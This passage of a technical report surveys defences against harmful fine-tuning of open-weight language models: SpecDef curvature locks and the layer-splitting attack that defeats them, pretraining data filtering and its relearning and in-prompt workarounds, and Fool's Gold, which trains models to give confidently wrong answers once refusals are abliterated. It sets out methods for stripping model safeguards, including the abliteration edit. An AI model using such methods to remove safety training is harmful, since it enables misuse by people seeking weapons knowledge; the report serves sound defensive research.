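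These earlier defences probably work by leaving the loss unusually flat in the directions that matter for the harmful task. They do not work by raising curvature, since Rosati and colleagues found no weight matrix in the defended models with a singular value above about 15, and the spectra looked much like the undefended model's. To test the flatness explanation, they used SpecDef as an attack, with a multiplier of only 10, to make the loss slightly sharper. RepNoise, which had withstood 510 steps in the same test, now reached 63% after 26. NPO failed after 73 steps. The result for TAR was less clear, as it averaged 51% after 70 steps and some runs diverged.

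### SpecDef under the same attacks

With a multiplier of 10,000 on the ELM model, every run diverged within about 20 steps at all five learning rates, and the score stayed near 20%. Rosati and colleagues reason that an attacker wants a working model, so they count divergence as a success for the defender.

Weaker settings can help the attacker. In a separate test on harmful questions and answers, the undefended Llama model took 293 steps at the lowest learning rate before more than 60% of its replies were harmful. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run ended by step 20, but at least one had not diverged. It had passed the harmfulness threshold much sooner than without the defence, with its perplexity still below double the starting value. Sharper curvature also makes the gradients larger, so training speeds up if the learning rate is just low enough to stay stable. Of the multipliers tested,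 only one million made every run diverge at every learning rate.

The larger gpt-oss-20b followed a similar pattern when the attacker used low-rank adapters. Without SpecDef, the model crossed the harmfulness threshold after 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. A multiplier of 1,000 failed to protect the model in some runs, while 10,000 made all runs diverge. But the test covered only three learning rates, none below 0.0001, and an experiment with Stable Diffusion suggests that lower rates matter. In that experiment, the attacker tried to restore Van Gogh's style to a version of the image generator that had lost it. With a multiplier of 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the attacked model produced only black images. With the same multiplier and a rate of 0.000001, the style came back about as fully as it did without SpecDef. A multiplier of one million still protected the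 model at 0.0000001, the lowest rate tested.

An attacker could also switch to an optimiser that corrects for curvature. Newton's method does this exactly, but it needs the whole Hessian, which is far too big to compute for a language model. Rosati and colleagues tried three practical alternatives. Sophia diverged in every run at a multiplier of 1,000, AdaHessian at 10,000 and Muon at 100,000. But at 1,000, Muon reached the 60% mark in 140 steps at one learning rate, compared with 316 on the undefended model. Sophia broke the earlier defences, usually in fewer than 90 steps at its lowest learning rate.

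Sophia and AdaHessian fail because they estimate only the Hessian's diagonal, which measures how the slope for each weight changes as that same weight moves. SpecDef puts the sharpest curvature off the diagonal, between weights in different layers, like $a$ and $c$ in the example above. The paper argues that even exact Newton's method would struggle, because its speed depends on how quickly the curvature changes, and SpecDef often increases that too. The experimental support is thin. On a toy problem small enough for Newton's method, accuracy was about 62% both with and without SpecDef, so the method had barely learned the task even without the defence.

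### Merging the layers again

All these attackers train the weights as they find them. An attacker who knows how SpecDef works can instead multiply the two matrices in the worked example together, recover $\operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$ and fine-tune as usual. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this. They didn't try to hide the compensating layers, because they had a more general attack that would work even if the layers were hidden.

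Hiding them would be difficult. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, consider a developer who disguises two neighbouring linear layers by inserting an arbitrary invertible matrix and its inverse between them. The attacker doesn't need to find that matrix, because it cancels when they multiply the layers. They can then decompose the product as $U\Sigma V^\top$ and share the stretch equally between two new layers, $U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$. If the product is $\operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$, each new layer stretches the first coordinate by $\sqrt{2}$. The result does not depend on the matrix the developer chose, and the calculation takes very little compute compared with training.

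Instead of relying on such algebra, a developer could train the model towards weights that are hard to fine-tune. Sakamoto and colleagues call this self-defeating, because the developer has to use optimisation to find weights that resist optimisation. They tried it on a small image classifier with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run made the loss very sharp while preserving the classifier's behaviour, even though simple rescaling shows that such weights exist. One small network is weak evidence about language models, but it illustrates a real difficulty, which is that the training has to damage the same gradients it uses to keep the model working.

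### Theorems 7 and 8

Rosati and colleagues prove two results for the case where a developer overcomes these problems and releases a model with large singular values that nobody can simply merge away.

Theorem 7 shows that any method that can raise the Hessian's $\sigma_1$ above every limit, while leaving the model's output essentially the same, must do so through the weight matrices. It assumes a feed-forward network, in which weight matrices alternate with activation functions that act on each number separately. It also assumes that the inputs have a limited size and that the activation functions have first and second derivatives no larger than about 1. Under these assumptions, the inputs and activation functions can add only a limited amount to the curvature, so an unlimited increase must come from the weights. The paper argues that the same holds for the attention and normalisation layers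 of modern language models under mild further conditions, and that exceptions would need a very unusual design.

Theorem 8 gives the cost of reversing the change. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any of the network's $n$ weight matrices. To bring every matrix's $\sigma_1$ down to $M^{1/k}$ or less, an attacker needs to insert at most

$$(k - 1)\,n$$

additional linear layers. The attacker splits each matrix into a product of $k$ matrices and shares the stretch equally among them.

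If the largest singular value is 10,000 and the attacker wants it to be 10, then $10{,}000^{1/k} = 10$ and $k = 4$. In the simplest case,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10000 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{4}.$$

Each matrix becomes four, so the attacker adds at most $3n$ layers, or 300 for a network with 100 weight matrices. If the developer squares the singular value, to 100 million, then $k = 8$ and the attacker adds at most $7n$ layers. The enlarged model's size grows linearly with $k$, but $k$ grows only logarithmically with the developer's multiplier. The developer also can't raise the multiplier indefinitely, because the largest number that a standard 32-bit format can hold is about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Reducing even that to 10 would take $k = 39$.

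The inserted layers make the model larger only during training. No activation function separates them, so the attacker can afterwards multiply them together and share a model no larger than the one they downloaded.

However, Theorem 8 is about singular values and does not by itself guarantee fast training. Four factors of 10 still multiply to 10,000, and the curvature between the layers on either side of them contains the whole product. Experiments are therefore needed, in part, to determine whether training recovers.

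### What the attack cost in practice

Rosati and colleagues first tried the attack on a single altered matrix in the ELM version of Llama-3.1-8B, at a learning rate of 0.00003. The table gives the steps needed to reach 60% on WMDP-bio. Without SpecDef, the same attack took 80 steps.

| Layers added | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | diverged | diverged | diverged |
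| 1 | 130 | diverged | diverged |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | diverged |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The results fit the theorem closely. Training diverged when one added layer split a multiplier of one million into two factors of 1,000, but worked when two added layers split it into three factors of 100. Across the table, training recovered whenever each factor was about 300 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more.

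Altering every layer of a model increases the resources the attack needs, because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2, a chat model with 360 million parameters, which normally stops refusing within 10 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The layers SpecDef inserted increased the model to 876 million parameters. To undo the defence, the attacker had to enlarge the model again, by a factor of about 4 when the multiplier was 100,000, about 6 when it was one million and about 10 when it was ten million.

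The paper reports memory use and speed for one enlarged model, which had 4.99 billion parameters. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A good home computer can handle that, and ten steps would take 75 seconds. The same proportional increases would matter much more for a model as large as Kimi K3, but an attacker would face them only if the developer could prevent the layers from being merged, and SpecDef provides no way to do that.

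### How far the proof reaches

Rosati and colleagues prove a limit on one class of defences, those that slow training by raising the largest curvature without changing the model's behaviour. The attacker in the proof knows that the developer has done this and has the resources to run a model several times the size. In the main text, they sometimes go further and apply the attack to any method that maximises training time for harmful goals. That claim also depends on dismissing bad local minima and greater distance as alternative ways to slow training, for which they cite earlier research rather than prove a new theorem. In the appendix, they are more careful and accept that the framework does not rule out defences like TAR and RepNoise as a class. Theorem 8 therefore does not explain why those two defences failed the tests above.

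Theorem 8 also supplies an actual attack and a limit on its size, which the general argument in the second section does not. A follow-up by Rosati and colleagues, *Removing Information Content*, concludes more generally that if a certificate stays the same when the weights are rewritten without changing the model's behaviour, it can guarantee no more than the fine-tuning time from the fastest version the attacker can reach. SpecDef and the attack on it are both rewrites of this kind.

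Rosati and colleagues distinguish between a safety regime, with no adversary, and a security regime, with a motivated one. They think SpecDef is useful in the safety regime because it can stop honest users from removing refusals by accident and help the developer avoid liability. In the security regime, they expect such defences to deter only attackers with little skill or money.

SpecDef is a poor fit for the first use because it prevents accidental damage to the refusals only by preventing fine-tuning. A hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own records has to undo the defence first, and is then as likely to damage the refusals as if the defence had never been there. SpecDef suits a developer who wants nobody to train the model at all. The 2025 paper by Rosati and colleagues makes a comparison that fits this aim better, between training locks and digital rights management, the technical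 locks on films and music. People can often break those locks, but doing so is illegal in many countries. A lock on weights could support a similar rule, since nobody merges compensating layers by accident. The rule would give an honest company a reason to leave the lock alone, but it would do little to stop someone who already intends to commit a serious crime.

Even a defence that completely prevented fine-tuning would leave other routes to misuse open. SpecDef keeps the model's answers the same, like the perfect obfuscation imagined in the second section, so it doesn't stop jailbreaks or distillation. Capping the learning rate doesn't stop abliteration either. SpecDef also doesn't remove knowledge. In the relearning tests, ELM had lowered the biology score, and SpecDef only made that drop harder to reverse.

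For future work, Rosati and colleagues suggest locks that affect only certain kinds of training data, which would let honest users keep fine-tuning. They also mention approved hardware and encryption, which the first section discussed. Another possibility, not covered by Theorem 8, is to make each training step take more resources instead of increasing the number of steps. Sakamoto and colleagues do this by replacing a large block in each layer of the model with a deep stack of thin layers that imitates it. Running the model doesn't require keeping the intermediate results from these layers, but training normally does, because they are used to compute the gradients. The attacker can't merge the thin layers, because each contains a non-linear step.

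Sakamoto and colleagues prove that, for an attacker who fine-tunes in the ordinary way, training time rises roughly in proportion to $d/r$, where $d$ is the width of the model and $r$ the width of the thin layers. The proof assumes that the attacker needs as much data as before and that memory for the replaced blocks limits training speed. For attackers who adapt, they again rely on tests. They tried freezing parts of the model, using low-rank adapters and training ordinary blocks to imitate the thin layers, and report that none of these made fine-tuning fast again. The lock also slows harmless fine-tuning.

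## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Most of the defences described so far start with a model that knows something harmful and try to make that knowledge hard to reach. A developer can also keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology relevant to weapons. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, co-author Stephen Casper said the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This comes close to claiming that misuse is impossible. Part of the claim can be proved, but the proof depends on what the training data contain and what the attacker can add to them.

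### Facts that are not in the model

Suppose a bank chooses a random 20-digit code for its vault, and the code never appears in a model's training data. No prompt, fine-tuning run or edit to the weights will get the code out of the model, however much computing power the attacker has, because the model contains no information about it. The attacker can only guess, and each guess has a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of being right.

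To put this more generally, let $S$ be the secret, $D$ the training data and $O$ the output of the attacked model. Let $X$ be everything the attacker adds after release, such as fine-tuning examples, documents in the prompt or the results of checking guesses. A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, states that no calculation can create information about $S$ that its inputs lack:

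$$I(S; O) \;\le\; I(S; D, X) \;=\; I(S; D) + I(S; X \mid D).$$

Here $I(S; O)$ is the number of bits that the output reveals about the secret. The first term on the right is what the training data reveal, and the second is what the attacker's material adds. If both are zero, every attack fails. Unlike any guarantee in the earlier sections, the bound covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet and needs no unproven assumptions. It is compatible with the general argument against impossibility proofs, because a filter can lower only the first term and nothing stops an attacker from raising the second.

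Much dangerous science is in published papers, which an attacker can collect, and some of it follows from harmless science that the developer wants the model to learn.

### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of key terms that a language model drew up from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological weapons. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training set, so simple word matching clears more than 90% of documents. The rest go to a small classifier, which uses the whole text to separate documents about the unwanted topics from those that only share some vocabulary with them. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used less than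 1% of the computing power that training did.

The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document the word list flags. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% of those in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training.

The effect of the filtering was hard to measure because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presents each option separately and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. On that version the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their scores on general tests were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

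Discarding whole documents wastes harmless material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

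### Ten thousand steps of relearning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by training them on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the word list. Each attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, at a learning rate of 0.00002. Two runs adjusted every weight and two used low-rank adapters. The filtered models resisted the attacks more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activity on harmful text.

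A second test gives better evidence that the knowledge was absent. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, much as harmless data had undone RepNoise, but it restored no dangerous knowledge in the filtered models. Abliteration should also fail against them, since it cannot add facts.

But the filtered models could still learn. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, say it takes the same 305 million tokens of training to recover the lost performance. They estimate that this run takes about ten hours on an H200 chip, which costs $50 at current rental prices. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not very many.

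The learning rate matters here too. In the relearning tests from the previous section, Rosati and colleagues found that the strictly filtered model rose from 40.8% to only 47.6% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps at a rate of 0.00001. At 0.00003 it passed 60% after about 126 steps, which is nearly twice as many as any of the nine earlier defences lasted at that rate, but far fewer than 10,000.

The two attacks used different data, which probably explains part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers, while Rosati and colleagues trained on about 1,000 questions from the benchmark. Practising on multiple-choice questions also teaches a model test-taking habits, such as picking the longest answer, so some of the 20-point rise may come from better guessing rather than recovered knowledge of biology. Even so, a developer who promises that a filtered model will stay below a given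 WMDP-Bio score cannot rely on the larger figure.

Much less training was enough in *DETER*. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with about a billion weights on text without medical documents, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. After 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. This is easier than passing a test of facts, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary. The unfiltered model was also small, so the filtered model had less to catch up on. The 100,000 tokens here and the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* measure different things, and no single number describes how much fine-tuning filtering can withstand.

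### The price of the missing documents

An attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part may be finding suitable training data. A model that merely refuses already has the dangerous facts, but a filtered model has to learn them, so the attacker's data must contain them.

Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good collection of training documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Suppose the collection costs $30,000 and the training run $50. Making the run ten times as long then adds $450, or 1.5%, to the total. A defence that multiplies the training steps needed would therefore hardly affect this attacker, whereas making the documents harder to find would hinder them.

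The work needed to collect the missing documents depends on the subject. Someone who already has them, or has the expertise to recognise them, needs to do little. Only one person has to do the work, since others can copy a finished collection as easily as a retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents their filter removed. Publishing them would have saved an attacker much of the work.

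Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the data are mostly public. They trained models with up to three billion weights that learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins rather than in language. Leaving out data on viruses made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but had little effect on other proteins. Training on the withheld data then restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time, not counting the work of finding the data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that controls on access to the models or the data may also be needed.

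*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about a genome model whose developers had excluded certain viral data: brief fine-tuning recovered part of the missing ability. Both studies measure technical skills only loosely related to causing harm, and neither shows that the retrained models would help anyone make a weapon. But they do show that filtering has little value against an attacker who can download the missing data.

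### Putting the answer in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. An expert would know the answers, but a layperson would need to read the abstract. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts, but when the prompt included the relevant abstract, they and the unfiltered model all did well.

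Filtering the training data does not remove a model's ability to use text in its prompt, and a developer cannot remove that ability without making the model useless. An attacker can therefore put the missing information in the prompt, either directly or through a search tool that adds retrieved text.

With circuit breaking added, a filtered model at first failed to answer even when given the abstract, so the two defences cover different weaknesses. But an attacker with the weights can fine-tune away the circuit breaking and then supply the abstract. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood this combined attack.

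Deep Ignorance points out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so a model that repeats it adds little. This argument is convincing for single facts, but less so when a model can read a hundred papers, reconcile their contradictions and explain why an experiment failed. The test didn't measure such work, because each answer was in a single abstract.

Rathi and Radford think this can help the defender, because a model without the dangerous knowledge has to reason at length about what it retrieves, which gives a classifier that monitors the reasoning more chances to detect misuse. This helps a company that runs the model as a service, but it doesn't protect against someone who runs the weights at home.

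### False documents and active suppression

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the model false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents on weapons-related biology in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other changed the text radically and kept returning to high-school cell biology. They mixed the rewritten documents into the last part of training.

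Training on the false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, though the models seemed slightly slower to relearn the real material. Their scores on WMDP-Bio often went up. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents still taught the model the subject's vocabulary, which helped it guess. They had also produced each document separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that the model could learn. A more careful set of falsehoods might work better, but it would have to be consistent across thousands of documents.

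Glarou and Jaggi used the removed documents differently. Their method, DETER, trains the model on the filtered text as usual, but after every 50 steps it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed text. They compared it with three alternatives, using models with about a billion weights. The table shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match the one trained on unfiltered text.

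| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 |
| The same, with unlearning after training | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering whole documents, with DETER | 2,090,000 |

DETER's advantage over filtering alone also grew with the model's size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million weights to a factor of 20 here. The gain is still small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training, and every model in the comparison caught up within the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran. They tested only small models, and only on medicine.

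### What the remaining data give away

A filter has to find nearly all the dangerous material. If a training set contains a million documents on a dangerous topic and the filter catches 99% of them, the model still trains on 10,000, about 40% as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Unwanted material also appears inside harmless documents. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through those pages. When they deliberately added errors to their own filter's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective.

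The evidence so far suggests that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for proteins. But no model in those studies had more than three billion weights. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models that can learn a skill from a handful of samples the filter missed.

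Even with a perfect filter, a model could infer some of the facts that were removed. Suppose a developer removes every mention of the boiling point of 1-pentanol, an ordinary alcohol. The training data still include the boiling points of the next smaller alcohol in the series, about 118°C, and the next larger one, about 157°C. Their average is 137.5°C, and the true figure is about 138°C. In the notation above, $I(S; D)$ is well above zero although the fact appears nowhere in $D$. The vault code was safe only because it could not be inferred from other facts.

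How far models can infer dangerous knowledge from the data that remains is an open question, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. The biological models offer some evidence on both sides. Wei and colleagues found that the genome model's internal activity contained useful signals about the excluded subject before any fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on permitted data recovered part of one lost skill, but their models did not readily learn to predict the withheld proteins from the others, which suggests that some knowledge does depend on having the right data. Better reasoning would let a model infer more from the same text, so a filter that is adequate for one generation of models may not be adequate for the next.

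The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judges that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because producing toxic text or agreeing to a harmful request takes no specialised facts, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. Filtering out toxic text has therefore given weak protection, and has sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. In the first section's terms, filtering can keep an attacker from getting a capable model, but it can't ensure that the model will refuse harmful requests.

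Hacking is harder to filter than biology because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A model that is meant to find and repair software flaws has to learn what flaws look like. This may be why Moonshot's removal of cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training had a modest effect.

### Models that are already public

Filtering has to happen before training. To apply it to an existing model, a developer must repeat the whole training run, and doing so doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded. The other defences in this report can be applied to a finished model before its release.

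Existing unfiltered models also weaken the protection of new filtered ones. An attacker can switch to an unfiltered model, as the second section described, or use one to write some of the text that the filtered model never saw. Unfiltered models therefore limit how much data an attacker has to collect, as well as how much computing power they need.

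## Fool's Gold: wrong answers once refusals are removed

Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge from attackers by leaving it out of the model's training data. A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and make its answers unreliable after an attack. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) trains a model to behave normally until someone removes its refusals, and then to give fluent, confident and wrong answers to hazardous questions. The defence targets abliteration, an edit that removes refusals without training. Russinovich does not claim that it stops attackers who fine-tune the model on answers they have already verified, since they already have the knowledge the defence is meant to withhold.

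Russinovich gives up on protecting the refusals because they are so easy to remove. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the creator of Heretic, a free abliteration tool, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

The defence can work even if some answers are right. Acting on a bad answer in chemistry or biology wastes time and materials, so Russinovich argues that a model that is often wrong, without indicating which answers are wrong, is of little use to an attacker. The main measure is the fatal-flaw rate, the share of answers judged to contain an error that makes the described procedure fail and that a layperson would not understand.

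### Decoys in computer security

Security researchers call this approach defensive deception. A defender who can't keep intruders out can still control what they find. Russinovich traces it to Clifford Stoll, who planted fabricated documents about a network called SDInet for an intruder to read. Later defenders set up honeypots, fake computer systems meant only to attract attacks.

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied the idea to stolen password files. The defender stores several false passwords next to each user's real one. A thief who cracks the file can't tell the real password from the false ones, and logging in with a false one sets off an alarm. The alarm depends on a separate server that records which password is real. A language model on the attacker's own machine has no such server, so its false answers can mislead the attacker but can't alert anyone.

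A closer precedent is Juels and Ristenpart's scheme in *Honey Encryption*. Decrypting an ordinary encrypted message with the wrong key usually produces gibberish, so an attacker can try every key until the text makes sense. Honey encryption makes wrong keys produce plausible false messages. Somebody who tries all 10,000 four-digit PINs on an encrypted card number would get thousands of believable card numbers and no hint of which is genuine. Beunardeau, Ferradi and colleagues note in *Honey Encryption for Language* (2017) that the attacker then needs additional information to recognise the right key, and that Juels and Ristenpart left natural-language messages as an open question. False prose has to be convincing in far more ways than a card number, which follows a simple format.

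A modern language model can write convincing false prose itself. Other researchers have already used decoys against jailbreaks, but in components that run alongside the model. An attacker who has the weights can leave those components out, so Russinovich puts the deception into the weights.

### Writing the false answers

The developer starts with the clean checkpoint and hazardous requests that it always refuses. They abliterate a copy, record its answers, and use an AI judge to discard any that are too poor to help anyone. The abliterated copy then rewrites each remaining answer so that one critical element is wrong, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps. The rest, including the tone and level of detail, should stay the same. If the answer were a bread recipe, the altered version might give an oven temperature of 90°C.

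For Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, Russinovich began with 601 requests. The model always refused 437 of them, and 322 led to answers good enough to use. Russinovich used 248 of these for training and held out 74 for validation. The rewriting produced 226 acceptable decoys.

Because the model writes its own decoys, they resemble what it would normally say. Each answer also has one fixed false value, which makes the deception harder to defeat by voting, as described below. After training, the model composes new answers and often gets more than one thing wrong. In one published example, chosen because it is safe to print, the model's recipe for an illegal drug starts with aspirin, baking soda and cola, but typical decoys are much less obvious.

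### Training under a simulated attack

Abliteration first estimates the refusal direction. The attacker averages the model's internal activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, subtracts the second average from the first, and scales the result to length 1. Call it $\hat{r}$. The attacker then edits each weight matrix $W$ that adds to the model's running internal activity:

$$W \leftarrow W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top W.$$

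If $\hat{r}$ were $(1, 0)$, a layer that used to output $(3, 5)$ would now output $(0, 5)$.

Russinovich simulates this edit while training the decoys, and re-estimates $\hat{r}$ every 100 steps because training can change it. With $\hat{r}$ fixed between estimates, the edit is a simple projection, so the developer can calculate how a change in the original weights affects the attacked model. TAR simulated an attack of many training steps, for which this calculation required too much compute.

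Let $\theta$ be the weights in training, $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ the same weights after the simulated attack, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model answers request $x$ with $y$. The first stage uses three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoy}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_{\mathcal{A}(\theta)}(\text{decoy} \mid x)\big],\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta}(\text{refusal} \mid x)\big],\\
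\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}\big)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoy}}$ makes the attacked model likely to give the decoy. The other two losses apply to the model without the attack and preserve its behaviour. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when the model still gives its original refusals. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much its probabilities on harmless text differ from those of the clean checkpoint, $\theta_0$. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ for 300 steps.

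After this stage, Qwen3-14B gave fatally flawed answers 39% of the time when abliterated. Further training on the same decoys would have helped little, because the model already reproduced them almost perfectly. The usable answers it still gave were new text, composed from knowledge it had retained.

The second stage therefore trains on the attacked model's own answers. The developer abliterates the current version, draws 16 answers to each training request and has the judge sort them. Each training pair consists of a fatally flawed answer $y_w$, which the model should prefer, and a usable answer $y_l$ to the same request, which it should avoid. The loss, known as direct preference optimisation, is

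$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(0.1 \,\log \frac{p(y_w)/p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{p(y_l)/p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $p$ is an answer's probability under the attacked current model, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under an attacked frozen copy. When the two models are identical, the loss is 0.69. If the flawed answer becomes ten times as likely and the usable one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. The two losses that preserve normal behaviour apply throughout.

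Four rounds of preference training raised Qwen3-14B's fatal-flaw rate from 39% to 90%. The first stage was still necessary, because in a test, preference training alone produced a rate of only 4.7%, close to the 3% of an undefended model.

### The marker experiment

In a separate experiment, Russinovich checked that simulating the attack during training ties the behaviour to it. Russinovich trained two versions of Qwen3-14B to begin certain answers with a harmless marker, the word "ABLITERATED!". One version learned the marker under simulated abliteration and the other through ordinary training, with the same losses protecting normal behaviour in both. Russinovich trained each version with three random seeds, abliterated it with a freshly estimated direction, and tested it on 101 new prompts.

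| How the model learned the marker | Probability before attack | Probability after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Under simulated abliteration | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Ordinary training | 78.31% | 0.14% |

Ordinary training evidently tied the marker to activity that abliteration removes, so the attack switched it off. After training under simulation, the attack switched it on instead. This is strong evidence that a developer can make a behaviour appear only after a particular edit to the weights. But the experiment used only one model, and a fixed word like the marker is much easier to learn than a plausible error in a procedure the model has never seen.

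### Results on eight models

Russinovich defended eight models from five families. Before measuring a defence, he required a working attack, one that reduced refusals to 20% or less, left the model's writing coherent, and produced answers that a judge recognised as genuine help. He adapted each attack to the defended weights and used the strongest attacks he could find, including published ones. This rules out mistaking a badly run attack for a strong defence, an error that made earlier defences look good.

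Seven of the eight models passed. Between 51% and 90% of their answers to unfamiliar hazardous requests had fatal flaws, 27 to 84 percentage points more than the same attack produced without the defence. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column uses prompts that were not used to choose which version of the model to keep.

| Model | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended | Defended, fresh prompts |
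|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (failed) | 13.6% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% | 57.9% |

The eighth model, Qwen3.8-27B, came out after Russinovich had fixed the method and the test prompts. The method's success on this model makes it less likely that he had tuned it to the models he already had.

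Among the models that passed, the defence raised the rate of fatal errors least on gpt-oss-20b, because the undefended model already made them often. On the fresh prompts, the undefended model made a fatal error in 49.7% of its answers, and the defence added only 13.5 points. The undefended gemma-4-31B was almost always right by the judge's standard, so nearly all the errors came from the defence.

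Some models could have reached higher rates but would have become less helpful to honest users. Russinovich stopped training when a further round made a model more than ten points less helpful on harmless requests. Qwen3.5-27B reached 73% after its second round of preference training but failed this check, so the tested version had only one round. Qwen3.5-9B failed the check after its first round and never reached the required 40%.

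The defended models' scores on the multiple-choice WMDP tests hardly changed, so the training had altered what the attacked models wrote without removing the underlying knowledge. The errors did not depend on the exact wording of the training requests. When Russinovich rephrased those requests, 84% of the attacked Qwen3-14B's answers still had fatal flaws, compared with 16% without the defence. The errors also appeared in responses to other kinds of harmful instructions, at lower rates.

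The defended model's answers look almost as good to an attacker as the undefended model's. StrongREJECT uses an automatic grader to rate how helpful answers to forbidden requests seem. On its weapons-related part, the attacked Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. Among the answers that looked reasonably good, 98% had fatal flaws with the defence, compared with 38% without it. A benchmark that counts only compliance would record the attack on the defended model as a success.

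Russinovich also tried to abliterate the deception by finding a direction linked to the false answers and removing it. Even with the judge's verdicts to guide the search, removing the best direction reduced flawed answers by only about nine points more than removing random ones did. Apparently no single direction was responsible for the deception, though one often is for refusal.

### Choosing and voting without correct answers

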